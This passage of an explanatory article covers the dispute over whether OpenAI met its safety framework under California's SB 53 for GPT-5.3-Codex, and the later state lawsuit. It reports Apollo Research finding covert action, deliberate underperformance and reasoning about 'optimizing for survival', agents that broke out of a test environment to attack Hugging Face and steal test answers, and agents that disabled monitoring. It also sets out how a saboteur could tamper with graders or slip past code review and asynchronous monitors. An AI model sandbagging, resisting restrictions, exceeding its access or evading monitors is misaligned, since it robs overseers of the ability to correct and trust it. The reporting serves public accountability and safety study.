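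METR's time-horizon estimate gives OpenAI some support, since it implied that the model had a 77% chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person an hour. If a secret plan required ten steps of that difficulty and any failure would ruin it, the model would succeed about 7% of the time (0.77^10). The model would also have to avoid being noticed, which METR's tasks do not require. But an agent can often recover from a failed step, and a company that runs thousands of agents gives a model many chances.

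GPT-5.3-Codex probably could not have reliably carried out a long campaign against its own developer. That bears on how dangerous the model was, but SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework. On compliance, the critics have the better case, because the framework, read naturally, required safeguards that OpenAI did not claim to have.

Under SB 53, OpenAI could have changed its framework by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it had added the autonomy condition on launch day, it would have had until 7 March to publish both. OpenAI instead presented the note as a clarification, which commits it to the position that the framework had always meant this. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires companies only to adopt a plan, change it when necessary, and neither violate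 it nor lie about it.

OpenAI would have a stronger defense if the attorney general accused it of misleading the public than if it were accused of failing to follow its framework. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and OpenAI had disclosed both its interpretation and its lack of a good test. The law has no matching exemption for failing to follow the framework.

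Mowshowitz thought the law gives other companies a reason to make vague commitments, since critics would have had a weaker case if OpenAI had promised less or been less open about what it lacked. He also doubted that a penalty of a few million dollars would persuade any company to delay a release by even a day.

### A model with access to its successor

OpenAI explained in the system card that the safeguards matter because strong hacking skills let a model get past the company's security measures, which are one of the main obstacles to sabotaging research or copying itself elsewhere. A model that can also work autonomously for long periods could plausibly succeed at either.

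An agent that helps build its successor would need to do less hacking to cause harm, because its job already gives it access. A customer's agent normally works in a sandbox on the customer's files, while OpenAI used Codex to monitor the training run, propose fixes for the new model's behavior and help analyze the tests. A misaligned agent in that position could alter a grader so that training rewards the wrong behavior, or write a classifier that overlooks one kind of complaint.

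A change like that might be only a few lines long, but its effects could outlast the agent that made it. Retiring the old model does not remove what the new one learned in training, and the new one may help build its successor. The damage would also be hard to trace, because several generations of models may have edited the code by the time anyone notices strange behavior.

Code review catches sabotage less reliably than honest mistakes, because a saboteur can put harmful code where reviewers look least carefully. Anthropic had raised a similar concern about Claude debugging its own evaluations.

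The risk exists even without recursive self-improvement, because an agent that only fixes bugs in the training software, as in the weak reading of OpenAI's claim, may still have enough access to tamper with it. OpenAI also made it harder to argue that its internal deployment was not "large-scale" by advertising how widely its researchers used the model. It did not make that argument in its published reply.

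The rule concerns internal deployment, and OpenAI staff were using early versions of the model during development, before its public release. If the duty existed, OpenAI may have needed the safeguards as soon as it had reason to treat those versions as High. The public dispute centred on 5 February because outsiders learned of the rating that day.

### Monitoring after the fact

OpenAI did monitor its internal agents. Before releasing GPT-5, it began checking models' written reasoning for signs of deception. This grew into a large system that, by February, had been monitoring internally deployed models for about five months. The system covered all internal use of Codex through standard harnesses, but it is unclear whether it also covered custom ones.

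The system worked asynchronously, reviewing the agents' records after they had acted. If an agent deleted test results at noon and the monitor flagged the session at one o'clock, staff could find out what happened and perhaps restore the data, but the monitor would have been too late to prevent the deletion. OpenAI acknowledged this limit and added that the monitoring could not adequately prevent an agent from subverting other safeguards.

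Still, OpenAI took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. The results are useful evidence because they come from real work, where a model is less likely to detect a test. OpenAI did not publish how many sessions it reviewed, how many the monitor flagged or how often the monitor missed something, so outsiders cannot judge how low the propensity was.

Even a very low rate of serious misbehavior can matter in a large company. If an agent did something seriously wrong in one session out of 10,000, and staff ran 5,000 sessions a day, the company could expect one such incident every two days. Asynchronous monitoring would be enough if each incident were small and reversible, but not if a single one could corrupt a training run or expose the model's weights.

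### What Apollo Research found

OpenAI had also asked Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, to examine a nearly finished version of GPT-5.3-Codex. The model scored 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It also substantially outperformed human experts in machine learning.

These scores average the best result in ten attempts, so they measure the model's peak performance. If every task were equally hard and each attempt either fully succeeded or fully failed, a score of 0.88 would correspond to a success rate of about 19% per attempt, and 0.75 to about 13%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true rates may be quite different. A best-of-ten score can't establish that a model is reliable enough for sabotage, where it can be caught after one failure.

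Apollo also used a simple setting, giving the model short engineering tasks in a sandbox and explicitly telling it to compromise another model through further training. Apollo did not test whether GPT-5.3-Codex would do this unprompted, or whether it could hide the sabotage from people and monitors in a working laboratory.

In separate tests of the model's inclinations, Apollo found low but nonzero rates of covert action, in which a model conceals or misrepresents information that its users or developers would consider important. The rates were similar to those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo also reported that the model deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, sometimes even when Apollo had given it no goal that would explain this. In some cases the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

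That result weakens the case for relying on proxy tests. A model that sometimes holds back when a high score seems likely to lead to restrictions might also hold back on a test of autonomy. Apollo saw the model hold back on knowledge questions, though nobody reported this on Terminal-Bench, where its scores rose sharply. But Apollo noted that the model's improved ability to sabotage might reduce confidence in safety arguments that depend mainly on a model being unable to do harm, as OpenAI's argument about long-range autonomy did.

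Apollo also found that about 0.55% of the tokens in the model's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, 34 times the share for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them, so a monitor that handles several languages could probably follow most of the reasoning. The foreign words were more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

### From the February complaint to the November lawsuit

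The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. At the time, Attorney General Rob Bonta was strengthening his staff's expertise through a new "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). By early December 2026, there was no public sign of an SB 53 case over GPT-5.3-Codex. The state may know more than the public, because the law keeps companies' summaries of internal risks out of public records.

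The question of autonomy came up again in July, when two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Johnston told Nolan that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "so where are the safeguards now". Both readings of the February rule would require safeguards for such a model, though OpenAI could argue that agents in a test environment do not count as a large-scale internal deployment.

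The attack is not evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability, because GPT-5.6 Sol, released five months later, was considerably stronger, and hundreds of agents took part. But the attack does show that OpenAI's reason for not needing the safeguards did not hold for long. In February, OpenAI had promised to clarify its intended meaning in a later version of the framework. By August it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported, and the breach had given it much larger problems to fix than one ambiguous passage.

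Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. The incidents that companies must report under SB 53 mostly involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and stealing test answers is far less serious. An incident can also qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

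OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it said that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, after the Astra releases, the Midas Project made a second allegation under the law. It said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint depends less on interpretation than the one in February, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

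OpenAI's October disclosures were closer to the February concern. It reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that its monitoring could not reliably prevent such subversion. The cases show that the missing safeguards addressed a real problem, which OpenAI had not solved eight months later. The agents were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the cases are not evidence that it did anything similar. In November, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

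Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that his office began investigating after the Hugging Face attack. The February complaint therefore does not seem to have prompted the investigation. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that Bonta had also served the company with an investigative subpoena.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the July attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. He also alleges that swarms of agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, and that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants a judge to order changes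 and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he describes.

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions or goals.

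The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, and its introduction covers the July attack and similar incidents rather than GPT-5.3-Codex. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that its safeguards were adequate. The Midas Project made a similar allegation in February. California's unfair competition law can apply to misleading statements and to business practices that break other laws, so a court may still have to decide how far a company's published safety promises bind it.
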